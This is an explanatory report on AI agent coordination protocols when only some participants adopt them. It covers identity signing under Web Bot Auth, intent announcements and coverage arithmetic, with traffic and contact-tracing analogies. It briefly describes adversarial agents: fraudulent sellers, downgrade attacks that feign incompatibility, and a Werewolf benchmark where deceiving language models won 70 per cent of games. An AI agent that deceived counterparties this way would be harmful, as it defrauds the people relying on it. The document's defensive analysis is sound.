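# Coordination protocols for AI agents when only some participants adopt them

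## What the protocols do and what partial adoption means

A coordination protocol for AI agents is a shared set of message formats and rules that lets independently built agents interact. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these agents from chatbots, which interact only with their user, and from conventional programs, which cannot adapt to a loosely worded task. An agent may make a phone call, buy goods online or change a shared document, so it interacts with people, services and other agents that its owner does not control.

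Protocols can make those meetings safer, but mostly for the participants that use them. An adopter is a participant that follows a given protocol, and a non-adopter is one that does not, whether through ignorance, cost or choice. No authority can make every agent on the web adopt a protocol, so what it would achieve if everyone followed it is a poor guide to what it achieves in practice.

A company that needs server hardware might give a purchasing agent a budget of $20,000 and send it to several sellers, each with a sales agent that can quote a price and close a deal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) works through a hypothetical purchase of this sort. Partway through the negotiation, the buyer notices a mistake and cuts the limit to $10,000, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes above the new limit. The seller has no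 way of knowing that anything is wrong. Adoption would be partial if only some of the sellers' agents followed the same protocols as the purchasing agent.

Parts of this arrangement already exist. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set parameters, although humans still negotiate for the suppliers. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some cardholders authorise an agent to complete a purchase, and the merchant and the banks can see that an agent made it. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found few that had deliberately connected agents to one another. Agents were more likely to meet by accident, in a shared calendar or codebase, or when a customer's agent used a service designed for people.

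### Identification, intent and conflict

Identification establishes who is acting and for whom. The seller needs to know that the purchasing agent belongs to a company that can pay, and the buyer needs to know that the sales agent belongs to a real seller. Chan and colleagues describe the core of this as identity binding, which means authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to the agent or its actions. Number plates and vehicle registries do the same for cars. The identity does not have to be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only in a dispute. Some schemes cover only one channel. For example, Web Bot Auth is a draft internet standard by which automated clients sign their web requests cryptographically.

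Identifying an agent doesn't ensure that it will behave well, so Chan and colleagues propose certification, meaning claims that others can check about which tools the agent can use, how much it may do without a human, and how it handles sensitive data. They also point out that one model can run as many separate copies for different users, so an agent ID has to identify the running copy and not just the product.

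In intent signalling, an agent announces what it is about to do, early enough for others to react. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes a protocol that requires this announcement before any action. The message carries an objective, a scope (the resources the agent will touch), a priority and an expiry time, and it can add the information the plan is based on. The purchasing agent might announce that it intends to reserve twelve servers from a particular seller, and set the announcement to expire after ten minutes. Such signals are useful because, according to *Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025), individually sensible choices can add up to a collective failure when agents share only their final decisions. For example, if five purchasing agents all pick the cheapest seller, they will exhaust its stock while other sellers still have plenty.

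Conflict resolution determines who yields when plans clash. Suppose two companies' agents both announce a reservation for the same twelve servers. Under MPAC, a coordinator, the component that puts a session's messages in order, detects the overlap and issues a report naming the parties, the type of conflict and its severity. Each agent can accept or dispute the report. The resource's owner or a designated arbiter, who may be human, then decides. If no decision arrives in time, the servers stay frozen and neither agent can take them.

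The protocols with the most industry backing do much less of this. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two, both now under a common industry foundation. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which has absorbed an earlier rival called ACP, lets one agent hand work to another. Under A2A, an agent publishes a card that lists its capabilities, but it need not reveal its plans, tools or prompts. Companies like this because it keeps their methods private, but it also makes it harder to work out afterwards what went wrong and who should pay.

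Researchers disagree about whether A2A suits independent parties. Qian and colleagues argue that it assumes a single principal, one person or organisation that owns and trusts every agent in the exchange, though they are promoting a protocol meant to fill that gap. Xiong and colleagues consider A2A's opacity attractive for work between organisations. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) places A2A in federations of enterprises, and decentralised designs such as ANP in open marketplaces. These views are compatible if A2A can carry a task from one company to another but leaves the companies to settle what happens when their plans conflict.

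Even two adopters can misunderstand each other. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, compared 18 agent protocols and found that most handle delivery and message format well but offer little support for clarifying what a message means. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent orders 18 bags of coffee for 03-07-2026, meaning 7 March, but a supplier's agent that reads the day first will deliver on 3 July. The message is valid on both sides, so checking its format will not catch the error.

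### Where these functions sit among other safeguards

Chan and colleagues use the term agent infrastructure for technical systems and shared protocols that lie outside the agents and shape how agents interact with the world. Another approach is to change the agent itself, for example by further training. Similarly, driver training changes the driver, while traffic lights and roundabouts are infrastructure. The two approaches usually work together, but only infrastructure can help a buyer who is having trouble with someone else's agent.

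The catalogue has three parts. Attribution, which includes identification, ties actions and properties to an agent, its user or another party. Interaction covers ways to shape an exchange while it is under way, including commitment devices such as escrow, which make promises enforceable, and communication between agents. Intent signalling and conflict resolution also fit here, although the catalogue lists neither by name. Response deals with harm after it occurs, through incident reports and rollbacks that void or undo an action.

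Partial adoption limits some of these tools far more than others. A communication protocol is useless if only one party has it, and an agent ID helps only where the other side can recognise it. But a company can benefit from installing an oversight layer alone, because the layer holds back suspicious actions until a person or a trusted system has reviewed them. Rollbacks are also useful against malfunctions when few others have adopted them. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that actors with few resources might begin with tools that do not need wide adoption. In the server purchase, the company can guard against its own agent's overspending on its own, but its defence against a fake seller depends on what the genuine sellers have installed.

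Aircraft carry equipment for the same jobs. A transponder is a radio that answers interrogations with the aircraft's identity and, in later versions, its altitude. ADS-B Out broadcasts the aircraft's satellite-derived position without waiting for an interrogation, and ADS-B In receives such broadcasts from other aircraft. An aircraft can have ADS-B Out without ADS-B In. TCAS, the airborne collision avoidance system, interrogates nearby transponders and issues instructions to pilots to climb or descend. It can guide its own aircraft away from one that has a transponder but no TCAS. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, which is one reason regulators require transponders in some airspace.

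### Who can insist on a protocol

An owner can choose which protocols their own agent uses, but whether they can also choose for the agents it interacts with depends on where the agents meet. In an August 2026 report for the Australian government, published under the name of its AI Safety Institute, Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

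Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. When a company's purchasing agent passes an approved order to its payment agent, the company can install any protocol it likes on both. If one of them lacks the protocol, that is an oversight a manager can correct.

Under federated governance, several organisations accept a common framework, either by mutual agreement or on terms set by a mediator such as a marketplace. The framework's agreement layer binds them to obligations and a way of settling disputes, and its infrastructure layer supplies things like shared identity checks and message formats. If the servers are sold in such a marketplace, the buyer no longer controls the sellers' agents, but the operator can still refuse entry to any that lack signed identities.

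In open environments no central body governs the agents. The purchasing agent searches the web, finds a seller nobody has vouched for and starts to negotiate. Participation in shared standards is voluntary, and Reid and colleagues call the standards' reach "incomplete by construction". The reasons are more institutional than technical. A commercial platform can issue credentials to its own agents but has no incentive to issue them to agents it does not control. Someone who runs an agent on private hardware has no comparable issuer. The number of agents is unbounded and they are spread over many jurisdictions, so there may be no single body with the standing to cover them all. Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, solved a similar problem for encrypted websites, but agents have no equivalent yet. Even a free issuer would reach only those who applied to it. Coverage, the share of encounters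 in which a protocol gives protection, will therefore stay below 100 per cent however good the protocol is.

A company that deploys agents in open settings can respond by restricting what they can do, for instance by letting them collect quotes but never pay, though this makes them less useful. Alternatively, it can leave the agents unrestricted, adopt the voluntary standards and look for counterparties that have done the same, but it is then exposed to everyone who has not adopted them.

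Companies can also misjudge which setting they are in. A seller that builds a sales chat for human customers may believe it governs every agent in the system. Once a customer sends an agent to use the chat, the seller no longer governs every agent, and it becomes a non-adopter of protocols it may not know exist.

### Four kinds of non-adopter

If the purchasing agent contacts four sellers and none returns a signed identity or an announcement the agent can read, the sellers may have nothing else in common.

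One non-adopter is a small parts dealer who bought a chat tool, switched it on and never learned that coordination protocols exist. Telling the dealer about them helps, but a better default helps more. If the tool's supplier turns the protocol on in its next update, the dealer adopts it without having to decide anything.

Another non-adopter is a discount reseller that knows about the protocol but does not want to pay for it. The reseller would need someone to manage cryptographic keys, keep logs and deal with failures, and it sees no extra sales in return. More information about the protocol will not change its decision, but cheaper tools, a subsidy, or a large customer that refuses to buy without a signature might.

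A big manufacturer may be following a rival standard, so its agents sign and announce everything in a format that the purchasing agent cannot read. The remedy is to translate between the two standards or merge them, as happened when A2A absorbed ACP. Paying the manufacturer to be more careful would not help, because it is already careful. Translation or merger can be hard to arrange. Reid and colleagues note that no institution has clearly taken on the job of making different vendors' identity systems work together, and Chan and colleagues add that a dominant firm can profit from incompatibility because it shuts competitors out.

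The last seller is a fraud and stays anonymous on purpose. Defaults, subsidies and translators have no effect on a hostile party, though it may adopt the protocol if that makes the fraud easier. Buyers can only limit the damage, through spending caps, human review of large payments, and refusal to deal above a certain sum. A legal mandate to adopt the protocol would not make the fraudster comply, but it could give the authorities grounds to act.

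Who the non-adopters are matters as much as how many there are. If 90 of 100 sellers' agents follow the protocol, the adoption rate by agent is 90 per cent whether the other ten belong to parts dealers or to criminals. But the buyer's risk and the sensible policy are very different in the two cases.

The purchasing agent cannot see which case it is in. Reid and colleagues warn that when nobody vouches for newcomers, agents can no longer tell a failure of coordination from an attack. They cite WOLF, a benchmark in which language models play the party game Werewolf. The deceiving side won 70 per cent of the games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* describes downgrade attacks, in which an adversary claims to be incompatible so that its target will accept a less secure message format. The purchasing agent cannot tell such a claim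 from the manufacturer's honest one.

Reid and colleagues advise assuming, in open environments, that any counterparty may be adversarial, however cooperative it seems at first. A company that follows this advice is harder to defraud, but it will also turn away the parts dealer, who may have had the best price.

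## How protection depends on the share of adopters

When 30 per cent of agents follow a protocol, it may protect 9 per cent of encounters if both parties must follow it, or 51 per cent if only one must.

A two-sided protocol protects an encounter only if both parties have adopted it. Announcements of intent are two-sided, because an agent that announces its plan to reserve twelve servers gains nothing if the other agent cannot read the message. A one-sided protocol protects an encounter if at least one party has adopted it. Suppose a buyer's agent orders 1,200 servers instead of twelve. If either the buyer or the seller holds large orders until a person has checked them, that person will probably catch the mistake.

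### Random meetings

Let p be the adoption rate, measured for now as the share of agents that are adopters. Suppose agents meet at random, so that adopters are no more likely than anyone else to meet other adopters. Both parties to an encounter are then adopters with probability p², which is the coverage of a two-sided protocol. Neither is an adopter with probability (1 − p)², so a one-sided protocol, which needs only one adopter, has coverage 1 − (1 − p)².

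Some tasks involve more than two parties. An order might pass through agents working for a buyer, a seller, a bank, a courier and a customs broker. If protection requires all n of them to adopt, coverage is pⁿ, where p is the share of adopters. Internet routing has the same difficulty, because every network on a path must adopt.

| Adoption rate by agent (p) | One-sided protocol | Two-sided protocol | All five parties must adopt |
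|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 51% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% | 3% |
| 90% | 99% | 81% | 59% |

To reach 90 per cent coverage, a one-sided protocol needs 68 per cent adoption, a two-sided one needs 95 per cent, and the five-party task needs 98 per cent.

The value of one more adopter also changes as adoption grows. A small rise in p increases two-sided coverage by 2p times that rise, and one-sided coverage by 2(1 − p) times. A company that adopts a two-sided protocol adds protection only to its encounters with existing adopters, who are few at first. With a one-sided protocol, it adds protection only to its encounters with non-adopters, because its encounters with adopters were already protected. Going from 10 to 20 per cent adoption therefore adds 3 points of coverage in the two-sided case and 17 in the one-sided case. Between 80 and 90 per cent, these figures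 are reversed.

These figures are averages over all encounters, and adopters are protected more often than the average. At 30 per cent adoption, an adopter of a two-sided protocol is protected in 30 per cent of its encounters, and a non-adopter in none.

### When adopters seek each other out

Agents rarely meet at random. A cautious company may send its purchasing agent to marketplaces that require signed identities, where it will mostly find other adopters. Suppose a fraction r of each agent's encounters are with its own type, adopter or non-adopter, and the rest are random. If p is the share of adopters, an adopter meets another adopter with probability r + (1 − r)p. Two-sided coverage is p times this, or p² + r p(1 − p), which is r p(1 − p) higher than if all encounters were random. Non-adopters also meet each other more often, so one-sided coverage falls by the same amount.

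Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.3 and r is 0.5. The correction is then 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 10.5 percentage points. Two-sided coverage rises from 9 to 19.5 per cent, while one-sided coverage falls from 51 to 40.5 per cent. If r were 1, adopters and non-adopters would never meet, and both kinds of protocol would cover 30 per cent.

This happens because clustering removes mixed encounters, those between an adopter and a non-adopter. For every two it removes, it adds one encounter between adopters and one between non-adopters. A two-sided protocol therefore goes from covering neither encounter to covering one, while a one-sided protocol goes from covering both to covering one.

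A market can also have the opposite effect, since buyers' agents mostly deal with sellers' agents and not with each other. If there are equal numbers of each, and 90 per cent of the buyers' agents and 10 per cent of the sellers' agents follow a protocol, the adoption rate across all agents is 50 per cent. But a two-sided protocol covers only 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 per cent, of purchases, compared with 25 per cent if agents met at random. A one-sided protocol covers 91 per cent instead of 75. Here, signing up the last few buyers adds very little to a two-sided protocol's coverage, and almost any effort is better directed at sellers.

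### Which adoption rate to use

Busy agents take part in more encounters, so p should be the adopters' share of traffic. Suppose ten of 100 agents are adopters and have 90 encounters a day each, while the other 90 agents have ten each. The adopters are 10 per cent of the agents but account for half the traffic. If agents otherwise meet at random, two-sided coverage is 25 per cent, whereas calculating it from the share of agents would give 1 per cent. If those ten busy agents were instead the only non-adopters, 90 per cent of agents would be adopters, but coverage would still be 25 per cent.

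Counts by product are even less suitable for the formulas. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 prominent agent products and leaves out companies' internal agents. Any count of the products that support a protocol gives a product with a thousand users the same weight as one with a hundred million.

Norway's first contact-tracing app for COVID-19 provides better data on traffic. The app was a two-sided protocol because it used Bluetooth to record nearby phones that were also running it. In *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing*, Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues (2021) analysed 26 million contacts from 18 days in spring 2020. About 28 per cent of adults had installed the app, but the number of phones in the data was equal to only 12.5 per cent of adults. Squaring these rates gives coverage of 7.8 per cent and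 1.6 per cent respectively, so estimating coverage from downloads could overstate it fivefold.

The number of contacts also varied widely between users. About 4 per cent of users had 50 contacts or more, and Elmokashfi and colleagues suggest that many were people like health workers, shopkeepers and rail conductors. Persuading a rail conductor to install the app would cover far more encounters than persuading someone who stays at home. These highly connected users also tended to meet each other, and 93 per cent of them had at least one other such user among their contacts. Among AI agents, adoption by a few large shopping or payment services could have a similar effect on coverage.

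Encounters also differ in how much harm they can do. If agents make 990 price requests with $10 at stake in each, and ten payments with $20,000 at stake in each, a protocol that covers every request and no payments covers 99 per cent of encounters but less than 5 per cent of the money at stake. Weighting each encounter by its potential harm corrects for this, as long as the weights stay fixed. They may change, because a fraudster can seek out payments that the protocol doesn't cover.

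### From coverage to remaining risk

Protocols also fail in encounters they cover. If C is coverage, weighted by harm, and f is the share of covered harm that the protocol fails to prevent, then the remaining risk is 1 − C(1 − f) times the original risk. This assumes that the protocol does not make uncovered encounters more dangerous.

In an invented example, a two-sided protocol fails 5 per cent of the time and a one-sided protocol fails 20 per cent of the time. At full adoption, the two-sided protocol leaves 5 per cent of the risk and the one-sided protocol leaves 20 per cent. At 30 per cent adoption with random meetings, the two-sided protocol leaves 91 per cent and the one-sided protocol leaves 59 per cent. Eliminating the two-sided protocol's failures at that adoption rate would reduce the risk by less than half a percentage point. The two-sided protocol is better only when adoption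 exceeds 91 per cent.

In the Norwegian data, an iPhone with the app detected another iPhone in 54 per cent of contacts, and an Android phone detected another Android phone in 74 per cent. A central server combined the reports, so only one of the two phones had to detect the other. By the same arithmetic as for a one-sided protocol, this raised detection to 79 per cent between iPhones (1 − (1 − 0.54)² = 0.79) and 93 per cent between Android phones. Elmokashfi and colleagues put detection at 80 per cent for the population as a whole. If 60 per cent of people used the app, both people would have it in 36 per cent of contacts, and it would detect 80 per cent of those, or roughly 30 per cent of all contacts.

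The detection rates come from real phones, but the quadratic curve that relates them to uptake is calculated on the assumption that users and non-users mix evenly. Uptake in Norway never rose high enough to check the curve.

The uptake needed depends on the other safeguards. In the same study's epidemic model, 40 per cent uptake was enough to make cases decline if people were already keeping their distance, so that each infected person would otherwise infect 1.5 others. If each would otherwise infect 2.7 others, uptake had to reach 95 per cent. Both results assume that infected people and their contacts isolate within hours.

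### A test on the road

Cruise control in cars is a closer test of the algebra. Ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC) uses a sensor to keep a set distance from the car in front. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) adds radio messages from the car in front about its speed and movements, so the car behind can react sooner and follow more closely. Shorter gaps let a lane carry more cars. But if the car in front isn't transmitting, CACC falls back to ordinary ACC.

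Shladover, Lu and colleagues (2011), in *Development and Evaluation of Selected Mobility Applications for VII*, lent test cars to 16 members of the public and recorded the following gaps they chose. The average gap with CACC was 45 per cent of the gap the same drivers chose with ACC. The team then used those gaps to simulate a single 6.5-kilometre freeway lane, with the different types of car entering in random order. With ACC alone, capacity stayed close to 2,050 cars an hour regardless of the share of cars that had it. With CACC on every car, capacity reached about 4,000.

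The study also included a cheaper device, a transmitter that broadcasts a car's position and speed but does not help the car that carries it. A car with this device is like an aircraft that has ADS-B Out but not ADS-B In, or a sales agent that signs its own messages but cannot check other agents' signatures. If every car without CACC has a transmitter, a CACC car can always follow closely, and the share of cars with short gaps rises from p² to p.

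These shares are enough to predict capacity. A lane's capacity is 3,600 seconds divided by the average time between cars, which is 1.76 seconds without CACC and 0.9 seconds if every car has it. When half the cars have CACC and the others do not transmit, a quarter of the cars keep the short interval. The average is then 1.54 seconds, which gives a capacity of about 2,330 cars an hour, compared with 2,365 in the simulation.

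| Share of cars with CACC | Others have ACC and do not transmit: simulated | Predicted from p² | Others drive manually and transmit: simulated | Predicted from p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,155 | 2,140 | 2,395 | 2,400 |
| 50% | 2,365 | 2,330 | 2,685 | 2,710 |
| 70% | 2,710 | 2,690 | 3,041 | 3,110 |
| 90% | 3,389 | 3,390 | 3,624 | 3,650 |

The fit is good, but the simulation assumed that cars were in random order and that CACC needs a transmitting car in front. However, it also included the small disturbances human drivers cause, and these did not make the calculation inaccurate. Fitting transmitters to all the cars without CACC raised capacity by less than 3 per cent when a tenth of cars had CACC and by about 14 per cent when half did, because more cars could then receive the signals.

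*Using Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) to Form High-Performance Vehicle Streams* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) considers a four-lane freeway on which cars can change lanes, rather than a single lane. Teams in Berkeley and Delft each built a model of it. At 40 per cent adoption, capacity was 14 per cent higher than without CACC in the Berkeley model and 11 per cent higher in the Delft model. At full adoption, it was 63 and 80 per cent higher. The first 40 per cent of adopters brought 22 per cent of the full gain in the Berkeley model and 13 per cent in the Delft model, fairly close to the 16 per cent that p² gives.

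The two studies disagree about when transmitters help most. In the four-lane Berkeley model, they raised capacity by about 4 per cent at 20 per cent adoption and hardly at all at 80 per cent. In the single-lane study, they still added 11 per cent at 80 per cent adoption. Liu and colleagues explain the small gain in the four-lane model by noting that at 80 per cent adoption, 96 per cent of CACC cars are already in a string of connected cars. But that figure includes the car at the head of each string, which cannot shorten its own gap. Only 80 per cent of CACC cars would have another one in front of them, so the explanation seems incomplete.

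Because the benefits are so small at first, Xiao, Wang and van Arem (2020), in *Traffic Flow Impacts of Converting an HOV Lane*, consider deliberately clustering CACC cars by giving them their own lane. At 40 per cent adoption, if CACC cars fill one lane of four, they make up only 20 per cent of the traffic in the other three. The share of all cars that can follow closely rises from 16 to 28 per cent, the same as setting r to 0.5. Liu and colleagues found that reserved lanes increased capacity at 40 and 60 per cent adoption. At 80 per cent, with three lanes reserved, the loss in the remaining lane cancelled the gain, although the formula still predicts better coverage. At these higher rates, reserved lanes also caused trouble near exits, where CACC cars had to cross the other traffic to leave.

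The absolute figures are less certain than the shape of the curve. *Clustering Strategies of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2019) reviews earlier simulations in which benefits appeared at 30 per cent adoption in one and only above 40 per cent in another. Texas's transport department is more cautious about the maximum, telling planners in *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) that full adoption might add up to 33 per cent. Road tests have confirmed that connected cars follow each other more closely, according to the US Department of Transportation, but no one has yet measured a whole freeway at different adoption rates.

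Low adoption can be slightly worse than none. In the Delft model, when 1,200 or more cars an hour joined from a slip road, average delays were 8 to 9 per cent longer with 20 per cent adoption than with no adoption. Liu and colleagues suggest this happened because CACC cars had to return to manual control to let others in, and then left large gaps. The coverage formulas cannot produce this result because they treat uncovered encounters as unchanged by adoption.

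Unlike CACC, speed limits that change with the traffic can achieve most of their benefit when only a minority of drivers comply. In *Development and Assessment of Selected Mobility Applications for VII*, Shladover, Lu and Nowakowski (2011) simulated five hours on a congested stretch of Interstate 80 in California, with lower limits upstream of a bottleneck to keep traffic from breaking down. Total delay fell by 71 per cent when every driver complied and by 66 per cent, more than nine-tenths as much, when only 30 per cent did. CACC on 30 per cent of cars, without transmitters on the rest, achieved about a twentieth of its full benefit. A slow driver holds back everyone behind, whether or not they have seen the limit, and Shladover and colleagues conclude that 30 per cent compliance is enough to stop the others from going faster. This depends on heavy traffic, because on an emptier road the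 other drivers could overtake.

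## Identification: signed agents, unsigned agents and what silence reveals

Web Bot Auth, the draft standard for signing web requests, protects a request only if the agent signs it and the website checks the signature. Suppose agents sign 20 per cent of their requests, and half of all requests go to sites that check signatures. If signed requests are as likely as unsigned ones to go to those sites, the protocol protects 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent, of all requests.

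Signing mainly protects against impersonation. Websites have long recognised automated visitors by their user-agent string, a line of text in which a browser or other program names itself, but any program can copy another's string. Websites also check the visitor's network address, but cloud companies rent out the same addresses to many customers. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft of the standard, proposes a cryptographic signature instead.

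### How an agent signs a request

Suppose the purchasing agent from the server example runs on a hosted service. The service's operator creates a private key for making signatures and a public key for checking them. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a reserved location on its own web domain. Websites fetch the file over an encrypted connection that authenticates the domain, which shows that whoever controls the domain put the key there.

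When the agent asks a seller's website for a price, it attaches three headers, which are lines of data sent with the request but not shown on the page. Signature-Agent gives the address of the key directory. Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the signature's creation and expiry times, and an identifier for the key. Signature contains the signature itself.

The signature must cover the domain the agent is visiting, so a dishonest seller cannot reuse a signed request at another seller's site. Covering the details of the request is optional, and anyone who obtains a signature without them can use it for any other page or action on the same site until it expires. An agent can limit this by also signing the page address and the type of request. An order for twelve servers would usually state the quantity in the body of the request, which the signature covers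 only if the agent adds a digest, a short code computed from the body's contents.

Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, reports that Cloudflare, whose network filters traffic to many websites, suggests about a minute because it does not check for reused signatures.

The seller's website, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, reads the headers, fetches the directory if it has no recent copy, finds the right key, and checks the signature and the times. It must look up the key together with the directory's address, because otherwise a fraudster could sign with their own key, name a reputable operator's directory, and pass the check.

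A site classes a request as verified if everything matches and as invalid if the signature or the times are wrong. Sometimes the site cannot decide, for instance because the operator's directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat such a request as unverified, not as a forgery. Otherwise one outage could make every agent from that operator look fraudulent to many sites.

The protocol has no way to revoke a stolen key. The operator can delete the key from its directory, but a website will keep accepting it until the site's saved copy of the directory expires. In the draft's sample directory, copies last for 24 hours, so a thief could impersonate the operator on that site for up to a day after the key is deleted.

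### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves only that someone holding a key from a particular address signed the request. It identifies the operator if the seller already knows who controls the address, which is easy for a large company's domain. With a domain registered yesterday, the seller can only recognise the same party next time. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and set up another. It can also run several at once, which is one of the new failures that arise in mixed populations.

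A signature does not guarantee good conduct. Cloudflare, which keeps a list of verified bots, acknowledged in *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) that identity alone is not enough. It now monitors whether listed bots respect sites' stated preferences and slow down when a site tells them they are sending too many requests. Signatures make this monitoring possible, since a site can only keep a record of conduct for a visitor it can recognise.

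The seller also can't tell from the signature what the user has authorised. Even after the buyer of the servers had cut the agent's limit to $10,000, the agent could still put a valid signature on a $15,000 order, and the seller would have no reason to refuse it. Meunier and Major leave delegation, the user's grant of authority to the agent, outside the protocol.

Cloudflare set out the consequences for websites in a position paper on 5 November 2026. According to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026), a site that deals with a hosted agent sees the agent but not the person behind it, and so bears the cost when a customer disputes an order. One new control uses a scrambled identifier, called a Hashed User ID, to let a site act against a single user of a shared agent without shutting out its other users. Cloudflare also announced a coalition to take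 delegation to standards bodies, but did not name its members.

Until there is a standard for delegation, sellers can limit what agents can do. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) recommends checking the operator's signature and the user's permission, setting spending caps, and asking the person to confirm anything unusual or irreversible. The caps and confirmations work even when the agent provides no evidence of identity. They are one-sided, as defined in the previous section, so they are useful at any adoption rate.

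A signature identifies the agent that makes a request, but the purchasing agent also needs to know whose agent is answering. Under A2A, it would check the seller's agent card, a structured file that lists the agent's name, provider, skills, network address and how callers must authenticate. The provider can choose to sign the card, which shows who wrote it, but the buyer still has to find out whether the servers it lists exist.

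### Who signs and who checks

Web Bot Auth is in use but is not yet a finished standard. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025 and began accepting signatures that July. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, adopted the Meunier and Major draft on 1 September 2026. The draft is intended for the standards track and will expire on 5 March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it.

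According to Rijo's explainer, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and so does Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which other companies run agents. Google signs only some requests from its own agent and describes this as experimental. Visa and Mastercard have built their agent payment schemes on the same foundation. Intermediaries such as Cloudflare do most of the checking, and Cloudflare requires operators to register their key directories first. Checking is easier to spread than signing because one intermediary can check signatures for many sites.

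Meta's personal agent, Muse, browses and shops for people from cloud servers, and until recently it did not identify itself. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura of DataDome, a bot detection and management company, noticed signatures on some of Muse's requests from about 12 October. Meta had not announced the change. At the end of October, Segura was still seeing relatively few signed requests from Meta.

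Adoption among products was low at the start of 2026. Of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in February, six supported A2A. Seven published a stable user-agent string and the network addresses they use, so a site can check one against the other. Six used strings that resemble an ordinary browser's. For 21 products, the team found no documentation that the agent discloses what it is by default. Google and Meta had not yet begun signing their agents' requests.

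Websites were no further ahead, and Cloudflare's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score* describes the web as not very ready for agents. In April 2026 Cloudflare scanned the 200,000 most visited domains, excluding types such as advertising servers that agents have no reason to visit. webhosting.today (2026) reports that 78 per cent had a robots.txt file, the long-established way to tell crawlers which pages to avoid, but only 4 per cent used it to state their preferences about AI. Fewer than 15 of the sites scanned had either an MCP server card or an API catalogue, files that list a site's tools and services for agents.

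A guide to the same score in Search Engine Journal puts adoption of Web Bot Auth at almost zero outside Cloudflare's own sites. The test looks for a key directory on the site's domain, which only sites that send signed requests need, so the low figure is less bad than it sounds. A shop can check its visitors' signatures without a directory, and if Cloudflare does the checking, the shop may not have installed anything. Cloudflare Radar's *AI Insights* page, which tracks these standards, also cautions that not all of them apply to every website.

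Coverage is best measured by the share of agent traffic that is signed, which depends heavily on a few operators. Southern (2026), in *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*, reports that two companies' agents made most of the agent requests that one security firm observed in a month. Most went to product and search pages, not checkouts. If Muse made half of all agent requests, Meta could raise the signed share by up to 50 percentage points by signing all of Muse's requests. In an index of 30 agent products, the share that sign would rise by about three points.

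The concentration on product pages matters too, because signatures on price checks do nothing to protect payments.

### What a missing signature reveals

Most web requests carry no signature, and Meunier and Major maintain that a site learns nothing about the sender from a missing signature. The sender might be a person, an honest agent whose operator has never heard of the protocol, or a fraudster. In terms of probability, the site does learn something, but a calculation shows that it is only a little.

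Suppose that of 1,000 visits to a shop, 400 come from people, 500 from benign agents and 100 from harmful agents, and that harmful agents never sign. The share of people is roughly realistic, but the split between benign and harmful agents is invented. Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive as saying that people make 42.5 per cent of requests for web content and automated systems make 57.5 per cent, although the automated share includes crawlers and other simple programs.

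Suppose a shop receives 1,000 visits, of which 400 are from people, 500 are from benign agents and 100 are harmful. If 20 per cent of the benign agents sign, 900 visits are unsigned and 11 per cent of those are harmful. If 95 per cent sign, 525 visits are unsigned and 19 per cent of those are harmful. Even at that level of adoption, a missing signature is weak evidence of harm, because people don't sign either and they make 400 of the 525 unsigned visits.

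| Benign agents that sign | Unsigned visits | Harmful share of unsigned visits | Harmful share if the site can exclude people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 900 | 11% | 20% |
| 50% | 750 | 13% | 29% |
| 80% | 600 | 17% | 50% |
| 95% | 525 | 19% | 80% |
| 100% | 500 | 20% | 100% |

If 95 per cent of benign agents signed, a shop that turned away every unsigned visitor would stop 100 harmful visits but lose 425 legitimate ones, 400 of them from people.

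The inference is much stronger on an interface that only software uses. There, the same rise in signing increases the harmful share of unsigned visits from 20 to 80 per cent. Half of that increase comes between 80 and 95 per cent adoption. A site that wants to learn something from missing signatures could therefore give agents a separate entrance. Cloudflare's scan suggests that very few sites advertise one so far.

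People may also become a smaller share of visitors. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) describes AI agents as the fastest-growing part of automated traffic. If the shop had 100 human visitors instead of 400, with the same number of agents, 44 per cent of unsigned visits would be harmful at 95 per cent signing.

Harmful agents can sign too, since anyone with a domain can publish a key. Suppose half of the 100 harmful agents sign, along with 95 per cent of benign agents. Then 10.5 per cent of the shop's unsigned visits are harmful, as are 9.5 per cent of its signed ones. A signature would no longer distinguish good visitors from bad, so the shop would have to judge each signer by its record.

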